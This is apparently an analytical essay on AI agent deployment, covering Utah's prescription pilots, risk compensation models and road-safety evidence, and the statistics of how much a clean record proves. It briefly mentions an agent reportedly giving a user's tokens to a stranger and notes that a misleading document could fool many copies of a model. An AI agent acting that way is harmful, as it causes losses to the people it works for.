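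August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Its first list of drugs is shorter than Doctronic's. It has about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Utah included outside evaluation and better links to health records in the August AI pilot from the start, but added them to Doctronic's pilot later.

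Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Its system assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and builds the plan from those codes. In the first phase, a licensed physical therapist reviews each plan.

The third company, Nolla Health, has a broader permission than Doctronic because its app may write a first prescription, not only a renewal. The app will grade a patient's acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles, and it can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Zach Boyd, who directs the policy office, called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The stakes are probably lower than for many drugs on Doctronic's list, since a wrong acne cream may irritate the skin, while a wrong decision about a blood thinner can cause a stroke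 or a serious bleed.

Nolla's agreement also sets pass marks, which Doctronic's does not. In the first phase, two doctors review each prescription. To advance, the app's decisions must match the reviewers' in at least 95% of cases, and the app must never miss a "hard stop", a sign that the patient should not have the drug. In the last phase, doctors still review at least 10% of cases.

Doctronic would fail a 95% agreement test if the standard were one doctor's opinion (91%), but pass if agreeing with either of two doctors were enough (97%). The rule about hard stops is harder to satisfy by redefining a measure, and it concerns the errors most likely to injure someone. However, a company can miss no hard stops simply because few patients who had them applied.

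More pilots may follow. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals, and Utah has signed framework agreements with its two largest health systems so that their departments can propose their own trials. Jim Hotaling, chief innovation officer at one of them, University of Utah Health, told FOX 13 News that the goal is "not to take the human out of the loop". But the phased agreements are meant to take doctors out of most individual decisions, while keeping one available for difficult cases.

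### Payments and physical plant

In payments, the main safeguard so far is a limit on what an agent may spend. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, sets such limits through mandates, which are instructions that the user signs cryptographically. A user who is present signs for the actual items and price, while one who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price for concert tickets, and the agent may buy once an offer meets them. Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in April 2025, in which an agent pays with a substitute card number whose use the network can restrict.

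A mandate is evidence of what the user authorised, which helps to settle who pays in a dispute. An agent with a poor record can receive the same mandate as one with a good record, so a mandate does not show that the agent will choose well. Its conditions protect the user by capping the loss. Such a cap could have saved most of the tokens that one OpenClaw agent reportedly gave to a stranger. The announcement of a protocol also does not show how many people let agents buy things while they are away, or what limits they choose.

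Water works and power stations have no simple equivalent of a spending limit, because one wrong command can damage equipment or injure people. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance does not record what operators have installed.

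In 2016 Google began using a machine-learning system from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the company announced that the system was adjusting the cooling directly. A local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, and staff could take back control at any time. The system, which was not built on a language model, had one narrow task, and engineers could write down the safe range for it in advance. Few of the actions a general-purpose agent might take on a company's cloud servers have such a range, which is one reason an engineer like Kunsman might prefer to read each command.

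### The reasons deployers give

In Utah, the main stated reason for bringing in agents was need. Doctronic's proposal begins with the time that renewals take up and the shortage of doctors, which affects all or part of every county in the state except five. Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Politico that costs were rising and clinicians were overstretched, especially in rural areas. She also wanted to give entrepreneurs a way to try products that might conflict with existing rules. When the state announced the October pilots, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health said that up to 40% of today's providers would retire by 2035.

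The shortage is a serious argument for accepting some risk. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. These are a vendor's figures, and the pilot has not shown that it reduces such deaths. But if patients go without a drug because no doctor is available to renew it, the agent should be compared partly with no renewal at all, and a system that makes occasional mistakes could still do more good than harm. The same argument could be made for an agent with no track record, because a shortage makes a reliable agent more valuable but is not evidence that any particular agent is reliable.

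The company also has a commercial reason to reach the later phases. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. The $4 fee leaves little to pay a doctor for reading each case. Holland & Knight see a related problem with American insurers paying a fee for each service. Autonomous software costs very little per extra use, so such fees could encourage more use without better results for patients.

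A good record was a secondary reason for starting the pilot. Officials said the 99.2% match helped inform their decision, but that figure came from the company and from a different task. New capabilities mattered even less. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as a good fit for what its system could already do, and does not mention a new model.

The record matters much more when an agent's permissions are later widened. The Doctronic and Nolla agreements both make reduced review depend, at least on paper, on results from the same task, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system is "proven safe and effective". At Google's data centres, the AI system similarly made recommendations for two years before it was given direct control, though the company's stated aim was to save energy with less work for the operators.

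These cases are too few to show how often agents are trusted with more because of a good record. In the case the public can examine most closely, Utah admitted Doctronic's agent because of need and cost, and required a good record before letting it work unsupervised. Utah has not yet had to decide whether the agent's record meets that requirement, or at least has not announced a decision.

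## Why would a more reliable agent be given riskier work?

Under Utah's contract, doctors will check fewer prescription renewals if Doctronic's agent does well. A deployer can have good reason to respond to a good record this way. Checking takes time and money, and it prevents less harm when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Once an agent is good enough, checking is no longer worthwhile for tasks where a mistake would do little harm. If the agent keeps improving, checking also stops being worthwhile for tasks where a mistake would do more harm.

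A simple model helps show whether this leads to more harm or less. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A limit that rises with reliability

Suppose a deployer decides, for each task in a pool, whether to let an agent do it without a check. Delegating a task saves an amount *b*. The agent fails at a share *p* of tasks, whatever their size, and a failure costs the whole of the possible loss *L*. The deployer delegates when the expected loss is at most the saving:

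$$pL \le b, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad L \le \frac{b}{p}$$

If the saving is $20 and the failure rate is 1%, the largest loss the deployer will accept is $2,000. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, that limit rises to $20,000. The deployer is no bolder than before, since the expected cost of failure is $20 in both cases.

The effect on total harm depends on how many tasks lie between the old limit and the new one. Suppose every task puts at least *m* at risk, and the share of tasks that put more than *x* at risk is *m*/*x*. If *m* is $100, then 5% of tasks put more than $2,000 at risk, and 0.5% put more than $20,000 at risk.

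The expected loss per task in the pool is the sum of the losses on all delegated tasks, each multiplied by the chance of failure. Tasks that the deployer keeps count as zero. The density of tasks at a possible loss of *x* is *m*/*x*², so

$$\text{expected loss} = \int_m^{b/p} p\,x \cdot \frac{m}{x^2}\,dx = p\,m \ln\frac{b}{pm}$$

| Failure rate | Largest loss accepted | Share of tasks delegated | Expected loss per task in the pool |
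| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $100 | 0% | $0 |
| 10% | $200 | 50% | $6.93 |
| 7.4% | $272 | 63% | $7.36 |
| 1% | $2,000 | 95% | $3.00 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 99.5% | $0.53 |

When the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls from about $3.00 to $0.53. It would have fallen to $0.30 if the deployer had kept the old limit of $2,000. Taking on larger tasks therefore cancels about 9% of the safety gain, a mild case of risk compensation.

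The new agent fails about once per 1,000 tasks, down from 9.5 with the old agent, but its average failure costs $530 instead of $315. Failures costing more than $2,000, which were impossible with the old agent, account for about 43% of the new agent's expected loss, even though the newly delegated tasks make up only 4.5% of the pool.

At the top of the table, by contrast, harm rises as the agent improves. An agent that fails at one task in five does no damage, because the deployer never uses it. As it improves, the deployer starts to delegate, and the expected loss climbs until the failure rate falls to about 7.4%. Further improvements then reduce the loss. Even at the peak, the deployer gains overall, saving about $12.60 per task in the pool and losing $7.36.

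Two of the assumptions make the lower rows look better than they might be in practice. One is that the pool of tasks stays the same size. A deployer who finds new uses for a reliable agent could delegate more tasks of every size, and 5.7 times as many tasks would bring the total loss back to its original level.

The other assumption is that every task saves the same $20. Larger tasks often cost more to check, so the saving may grow with the stakes. If the saving were always 0.5% of the possible loss, the deployer would delegate nothing to an agent with a 1% failure rate and everything to an agent with a 0.1% failure rate, including tasks that could lose millions.

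### If the failure rate is wrong

So far we have assumed that the deployer knows the true failure rate on every task. In practice, the deployer would estimate the 0.1% from tasks the agent has already done, which were all below the old limit. Larger tasks may be longer or less familiar, and the agent may fail at them more often.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% on the old tasks but 2% on those above $2,000. The old tasks still contribute $0.30 to the expected loss, and the new ones add 2% × $100 × ln 10, or about $4.60, for a total of about $4.90. The deployer was losing $3.00 with the less reliable agent, so total losses have risen by more than 60%, even though the agent now fails at fewer than two tasks per 1,000, a fifth as many as before.

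Delegating the new tasks saves the deployer only $0.90 per task in the pool, because there are so few of them. At a failure rate of 0.39% on the new tasks, failures cost as much as delegation saves, and above that rate the deployer loses money by delegating them. But total losses don't exceed those with the old agent until the failure rate on the new tasks passes roughly 1.2%. Between these two rates, a comparison of losses before and after the change would make the decision look like a success.

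### Losses that other people bear

The deployer in this model also pays for every failure, as Summer Yue did, but in medicine much of the loss falls on patients. A deployer who bears only a share *a* of each loss, and ignores the rest, will delegate when

$$a\,p\,L \le b, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad L \le \frac{b}{a\,p}$$

If the deployer bears only a tenth of each loss, the limit for the agent with a 0.1% failure rate rises from $20,000 to $200,000. The expected loss per task rises only from $0.53 to $0.76, because tasks above $20,000 are rare in this pool. But the extra delegation makes people worse off overall, because each of these larger tasks saves the deployer $20 and imposes an expected loss of $20 to $200, nine-tenths of it on others.

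The damage is much greater if the deployer is also wrong about the failure rate. If the true rate is 2% on all tasks above $2,000, the expected loss is about $9.50 per task. The deployer pays only $0.95 of this and saves nearly $20, so the arrangement still looks very profitable to the deployer.

Liability can correct this by making the deployer bear more of the loss. Utah's contract does this in part by preserving patients' right to sue. The deployer's share of the loss can also exceed 100%. A hospital whose agent injures one patient may lose the trust of thousands of others, and fear of that could lead it to withhold tasks worth delegating.

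### When safety work backfires

In the threshold model, a well-informed deployer gives back little of the safety gain because few large tasks are left to delegate. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, considers a decision-maker who can always gain more by going further. His example is an AI lab choosing how capable a system to deploy, or how widely, when the system might wipe out humanity. He notes that the same formula could describe anyone who deploys something that might fail badly. The lab's expected utility is

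$$EU = P\,(C + k), \qquad P = e^{-C/S}$$

*P* is the probability that no catastrophe happens, which Trammell calls survival. *C* is capability or extent of deployment, scaled so that each extra unit adds one unit of benefit. *S* is the amount of safety work others have done. *k* is how much worse the lab considers a catastrophe than life without the system.

More capability brings more benefit but lowers the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives the lab's best choice, and putting that choice back into the formula gives the probability of survival:

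$$C = S - k, \qquad P = e^{-(1 - k/S)}$$

If *k* is zero, the lab responds to more safety work by raising capability in exact proportion, so the probability of survival stays at 1/*e*, or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.

If *k* is positive, which Trammell presumes is the more typical case, safety work lowers the probability of survival. As long as *S* is no greater than *k*, the lab judges the system too dangerous to deploy, and survival is certain. Once further safety work raises *S* above *k*, the lab deploys the system, and the probability of survival falls from 100% towards 37%. Safety work raises the probability only if *k* is negative, meaning that the lab would rather risk the catastrophe than go without the system.

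Safety work has this effect because it lets the lab add capability without adding risk. In this formula, doubling *S* allows the lab to double *C* at the same level of risk. Trammell compares it to a better way of growing carrots, which gets a shopper more carrots for her money but may not lead her to buy more potatoes. The lab likewise ends up with more capability and no more safety. He expects labs to offset less of the safety gain when the work makes a modest system safer but does less for a more dangerous one.

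The result also requires that the benefits of extra capability never run out. Trammell relaxes this by putting a maximum on *C*. In an invented example, *k* is 1 and the maximum is 9. As safety work increases from 1 to 10, the lab raises capability from zero to the maximum, and the chance of survival falls from 100% to about 41%. After that, the lab gains nothing from extra capability, so more safety work raises the chance of survival, to 64% when *S* is 20 and 91% when *S* is 100.

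His real-world example is flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements led to more crashes because they made flying common. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, and airlines had little reason to give up that safety, since reckless flying would save passengers little more than a few minutes and a small part of the fare.

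The threshold model has the same shape for the same reason. At a failure rate of 20%, the deployer has delegated nothing and could still gain the full $20 per task. At 1%, the deployer already gets $19 of that $20, so a more reliable agent gives them little more incentive.

The lab in Trammell's model can also misjudge the risk. If it believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses more capability at every level of *S*. With *k* at zero, the chance of survival drops from 37% to about 14%, and more safety work still doesn't change it. The lab compensates more strongly if it overestimates how much each addition to *S* achieves, as a deployer might after reading too much into an agent's latest improvement.

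Safety work "backfires" only in the sense that it lowers the chance of survival. The lab's own expected utility still rises with safety work even when this happens, because the added benefit justifies the added risk by the lab's own standards. People who share the danger but little of the benefit, such as a deployer's customers, have reason to object.

A reader replied to Trammell that compensation requires people to be holding back out of concern for safety, and that AI developers mostly weren't. Trammell agreed that they weren't holding back much at the time but thought they might hold back more as systems became more dangerous. Deployers of agents clearly do hold back in some areas, as Chad Kunsman does with production infrastructure and Utah does with prescriptions. Either could become less cautious if agents became more reliable.

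Trammell thinks compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain, because people take time to respond to a safer system and the benefits of going further are often limited. His model is meant to help reason about particular cases, but it can't show how large the effect is in any of them.

### Ordinary drivers

Economists have looked for risk compensation mainly on the roads. Peltzman (1975), in *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, examined the safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that regulation had not reduced deaths, because drivers' reactions and other offsetting effects had cancelled almost all of the benefit. He found fewer deaths among car occupants, but more among pedestrians, and more non-fatal accidents. If he was right, drivers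 benefited from driving faster or less carefully, while people outside the car suffered part of the resulting harm.

The estimate depended on a guess about what would have happened without the rules. In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking his research assistant to estimate the death rate in a world without seat belts and compare it with the actual one. The assistant could find no benefit. An estimate like this can be wrong if anything else that affects road deaths changed during the same years.

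Several researchers re-ran Peltzman's analysis and disagreed with him. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman grouped deaths and to his stand-ins for causes he couldn't measure directly. After correcting for the number of cars and motorcycles involved, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths and had not affected pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and also found little or no offsetting.

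Other studies found a partial effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some offsetting but judged that it cancelled only a small part of the safety devices' benefit. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer to Peltzman, estimating a sizeable offset, though with a wide margin of error. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests of car safety policies had found some offsetting. But those tests used population totals, which can't show how individual drivers reacted to safer cars.

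Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used a better method to separate cause from coincidence. American states adopted seat-belt laws at different times between 1984 and the mid-1990s, mostly for political reasons unrelated to trends in road deaths. They used data on belt use and deaths in all the states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 to study the changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

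Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for another offence raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, while laws that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted raised it by about 22. A 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths in cars by about 0.13%. On these figures, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year.

To test for compensation, Cohen and Einav counted the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can't protect these people, so more of them should have died if belts made drivers careless. In a simple comparison, deaths outside cars were higher where more people wore belts, but this may be because people wear belts where the roads are dangerous. When the researchers used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

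This kind of confusion had misled earlier researchers. Garbacz rejected Peltzman's theory in 1985 but came to accept it after finding that higher belt use was associated with more deaths. Cohen and Einav attribute that finding to people choosing to wear belts when driving is riskier.

Cohen and Einav's results make complete compensation unlikely, but they don't rule out a partial effect. Their main estimate is that a 1% rise in belt use lowers deaths outside cars by 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The upper end of the 95% range is a rise of about 0.2%. That would mean about 10 more deaths a year among the roughly 5,000 outside cars, compared with about 47 fewer among the 35,000 in cars. A second version of their analysis is less precise, and the upper end of its range would offset about two-fifths of the lives saved.

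*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from the weaker law to the stronger one. The stronger laws reduced deaths in cars by 5–9%. Most estimates for people outside cars showed no effect, but a few pointed to an increase in deaths, especially when the researchers gave more weight to states with larger populations.

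One of Trammell's doubts about studies that find no compensation is that people may need time to react, and the longer period helps to address it. If drivers had slowly become less careful, the benefit of the laws should have shrunk. In Anderson and colleagues' main comparison, deaths in cars were about 5% lower in the year a stronger law took effect and 9% lower after four or more years. Deaths outside cars did not rise detectably over that time.

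### Drivers with more to gain

Better brakes, unlike seat belts, directly help a driver go faster. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an unusually strong test of their effect. In Munich in the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. The random assignment kept careful drivers from choosing the safer cars. Tests had shown that the brakes had significant safety advantages, but the two groups of taxis crashed at about the same rate, though in different kinds of accident.

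The researchers identified six ways the taxi drivers compensated. One was driving less attentively because they felt safer, which is close to automation complacency. Another was overestimating how much the brakes helped in certain conditions, much as a deployer might assume that a 0.1% failure rate will carry over to larger tasks. Because the drivers may have misjudged the brakes or paid less attention, equal crash rates don't show that they knowingly traded safety for speed.

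Racing drivers have the strongest reason to trade added safety for speed, because driving slightly faster can win a race. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them.

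Trammell reports that the evidence for a large effect is also especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). He attributes the difference from ordinary driving to how much people give up by driving safely. Slowing down for safety greatly reduces a racing driver's chance of winning, but adds only a few minutes to a commuter's trip.

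Smaller gains in safety have smaller effects on behavior. Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, reports that people drive faster on well-lit roads than on comparable unlit ones, which cancels part of the safety benefit of the lighting.

Compensation is complete in Formula One and apparently in the Munich crash rates. It is also complete in Peltzman's original estimate, but later work makes that estimate hard to accept. Several studies of ordinary drivers find partial compensation, while the better-designed studies of seat-belt laws mostly detect none. These studies are not a representative sample of safety measures, so we can't use them to estimate a typical percentage. They fit Trammell's prediction that compensation is strongest where people have a lot to gain from taking more risk.

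By that standard, many deployers of agents are more like racing drivers than commuters who put on a seat belt. They use the agent every day and can see when it improves, whereas a driver may never find out what a seat belt does in a crash. They can also gain a lot by handing over work that they still check or do themselves, and some face competitors who may do so first. Compensation may therefore be strong while deployers still have much valuable work to hand over, and weaker once they have delegated most of what they want to. This is an inference from cars to software, and Claude Code's usage figures can't test it because they record permission settings but not losses.

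## How much does a clean record prove about higher-stakes tasks?

A deployer who gives an agent larger tasks needs to know how often it will fail at them. Usually the only evidence is that the agent has done smaller tasks without anything serious going wrong. Even if the new tasks are exactly like the old ones, there is a mathematical limit to what such a record can prove.

### The rule of three

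Suppose an agent fails at each task with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the other tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians often look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

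If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A clean record with 250 patients, the number in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, shows with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous mistakes is below 1.2%. A system that made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 84 would still have a 5% chance of getting through that phase without making one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases.

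A single failure among the 250 cases raises the bound to about 1.9%. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's mistakes, 250 cases with no recorded failures provide only as much evidence as 125 cases in which every mistake would be caught, and the bound doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Repeating a task adds less evidence than doing a new one. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated online services. Their main comparison ran each model five times on each of 11 services. They calculated that treating each model's 55 runs as independent would have understated the margin of error by roughly half. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise separates variation between runs of the same task from differences between tasks.

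The rule also shows how long a record needs to be before the stakes rise. If a failure costs the whole possible loss *L*, the bound on the expected loss per task is 3*L*/*n*. When *L* rises tenfold, *n* has to rise tenfold to keep that bound the same. The table applies this to a deployer who saves $20 by delegating a task and wants the expected loss to stay within $20:

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Largest loss the deployer can accept |
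| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | About $1,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $200,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $2 million |

This assumes the deployer knows the worst possible loss, *L*. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. A deployer who estimates *L* from the failures seen so far will probably set it too low.

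A clean record also proves less when the agent will handle many more cases than it has so far. If we assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, an agent with 250 clean cases has about an even chance of getting through the next 250 without a failure, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next 2,500.

### How long a test would take

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

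They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one example, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

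*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is as dependable as it needs to be. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of dependability that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of demonstrating high dependability.

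These results mean that testing can't prove failures are extremely rare, but it can feasibly show a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Developers can also test agents faster than the agents would work in practice, as Butler and Finelli found for slow systems generally. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but can process a test input every tenth of a second, needs about 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target. They warned, however, that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct. If a doctor needed ten minutes to judge each simulated prescription renewal, 30,000 of them would take 5,000 hours. That is expensive but possible, provided that the simulated patients resemble real ones.

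### Using what is already known

The rule of three ignores everything the deployer knew about the agent before the test. Engineers may have good reason to trust a system because of its design, and that can shorten the test. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert judgement will probably remain part of claims about dependability, and that engineers should state their confidence in it formally. In conservative Bayesian inference, an approach associated with this work, the expert states only a limited belief. The analyst then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief and updates on the test results.

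In an invented example, an engineer is 90% sure that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The deployer wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the engineer's remaining 10% of belief is all on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, which takes the most clean tasks to rule out. Even then, about 830 clean tasks are enough, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

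How much testing the prior belief saves depends on how sure the engineer was. If the engineer was only 60% sure, the deployer still needs about 2,820 clean tasks, so the belief hardly helps. Testing also can't raise the guaranteed confidence in the original claim of 1 in 10,000 above 90%, because the true rate might be only slightly higher than 1 in 10,000, and no practical test could distinguish the two rates.

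For an agent, the 90% is hard to justify. An engineer can read the code that enforces a spending cap and be confident that no payment will exceed it, but nobody can yet read a language model's parameters and conclude that it will rarely misjudge a patient's answers. Prior evidence about design therefore supports claims about the software around the model much better than claims about the model's judgement.

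### Different tasks and different models

These bounds apply only to future tasks drawn from the same mix as the past ones. Reliability engineers call that mix the operational profile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have no fixed profile, because they encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. What counts as a failure is also unsettled, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Anyone who claims that an agent is dependable therefore has to state the conditions the claim covers, as *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) advised for software in general.

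A long record can contain very few high-stakes tasks. Suppose an agent renews prescriptions for 250 patients without an error, and ten of them take blood thinners. The 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1.2% for the whole group, but 26% for the patients on blood thinners. The other 240 cases are evidence about those patients only to the extent that the agent handles blood thinners as it handles other drugs. They may show that it reads labels correctly, but not that it recognises the early signs of a bleed.

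Valuable work may differ from the record in several ways, one of which is that its tasks may be longer. The models that Wan and colleagues tested succeeded at 93% of individual subtasks but only 74% of chains of 20 subtasks. The 74% excludes chains that no model passed, which may have had unclear instructions, and including them lowers it to 61%. Both chain figures are higher than they would be if the steps were independent. Success on the chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates on their parts, so multiplying those rates can be too pessimistic about long tasks.

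Changing the model also weakens the evidence, because the old model produced the record. A deployer whose agent does 1,000 tasks a week needs 30 weeks to collect 30,000, and the developer may well release a new model in that time. The old record is still useful if the two models behave alike, but a higher average score doesn't show that the new model avoids every rare failure the old one avoided. Behavior can change even without an announced update. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the same model the same prompts every day to detect such drift.

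Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Safety engineers once hoped to build very reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

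Those programs at least had different authors, whereas copies of a language model share the same parameters, so a misleading document that fools one copy is likely to fool many others. This limits what a large deployment can prove quickly. A thousand copies might complete 30,000 tasks in one uneventful week, but none of those tasks would test how the agent behaves during a network outage or a new kind of fraud. When such an event happens, many copies may fail at the same time.

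### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose Agent A always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, A succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks and B on about 33%. Researchers call the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed pass^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@*k*.

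Once A has succeeded at a task, the deployer can rely on it to do the same task again, whereas B may fail next time. A consistent agent like A can therefore earn trust quickly on a familiar task, but its record there is a poor guide to other tasks. If the deployer moves A to the kind of work it can't do, its failure rate goes from 20% to 100%, while B's stays at 20%.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used twelve measures to assess four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measure of consistency takes the success rate $\hat p$ on each task over repeated runs and averages $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over all tasks. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.36, although their accuracy is the same.

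The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set had 165 tasks that required web browsing and work with files. The other had 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, after the team removed those with known errors. The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. It also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

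Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on the web-browsing tasks they had become no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence on those tasks would therefore be a poor guide to which results a person should check.

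Safety was a partial exception, because the newest models broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common problem. But 26 tasks are too few to show that serious violations are rare enough for high-stakes use. Even if an agent completed all 26 without one, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious violations would be about 11%. The severity scale also counted a violation in the worst category only four times as much as one in the mildest, while in real use, deleting a company's database could do thousands of times as much damage as a minor error.

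In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that agents would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before inconsistency stopped mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work. By the rule of three, demonstrating those levels would take 3,000 to 300,000 tasks without a failure. They doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach those levels, but listed reasons they might be wrong. One was that reliability could be improving quickly even if it was improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expected each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

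Some later results are more encouraging. *APIFlow-Bench*, which the software company Postman published in August 2026, found that requiring success in all five runs of a task lowered the leading models' scores by only 1.8–3.8 points. Weaker models could often do a task once but not five times in a row. Across all 19 models, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs varied by seven percentage points, while the share solved every time varied by 44.

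*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar improvement among agents that diagnose the causes of faults. With a weaker model, Luna, the agents solved 32–36% of cases in some but not all of three attempts. With a stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2–7 points. Here the stronger model mostly made the agents more consistent, the opposite of what the Princeton results would suggest.

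Even the newest models are inconsistent on very hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks that the talent company Toptal had selected because current models found them difficult. In five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only nine. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A deployer who needs only one good solution from several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while one who can't check the results might prefer Astra.

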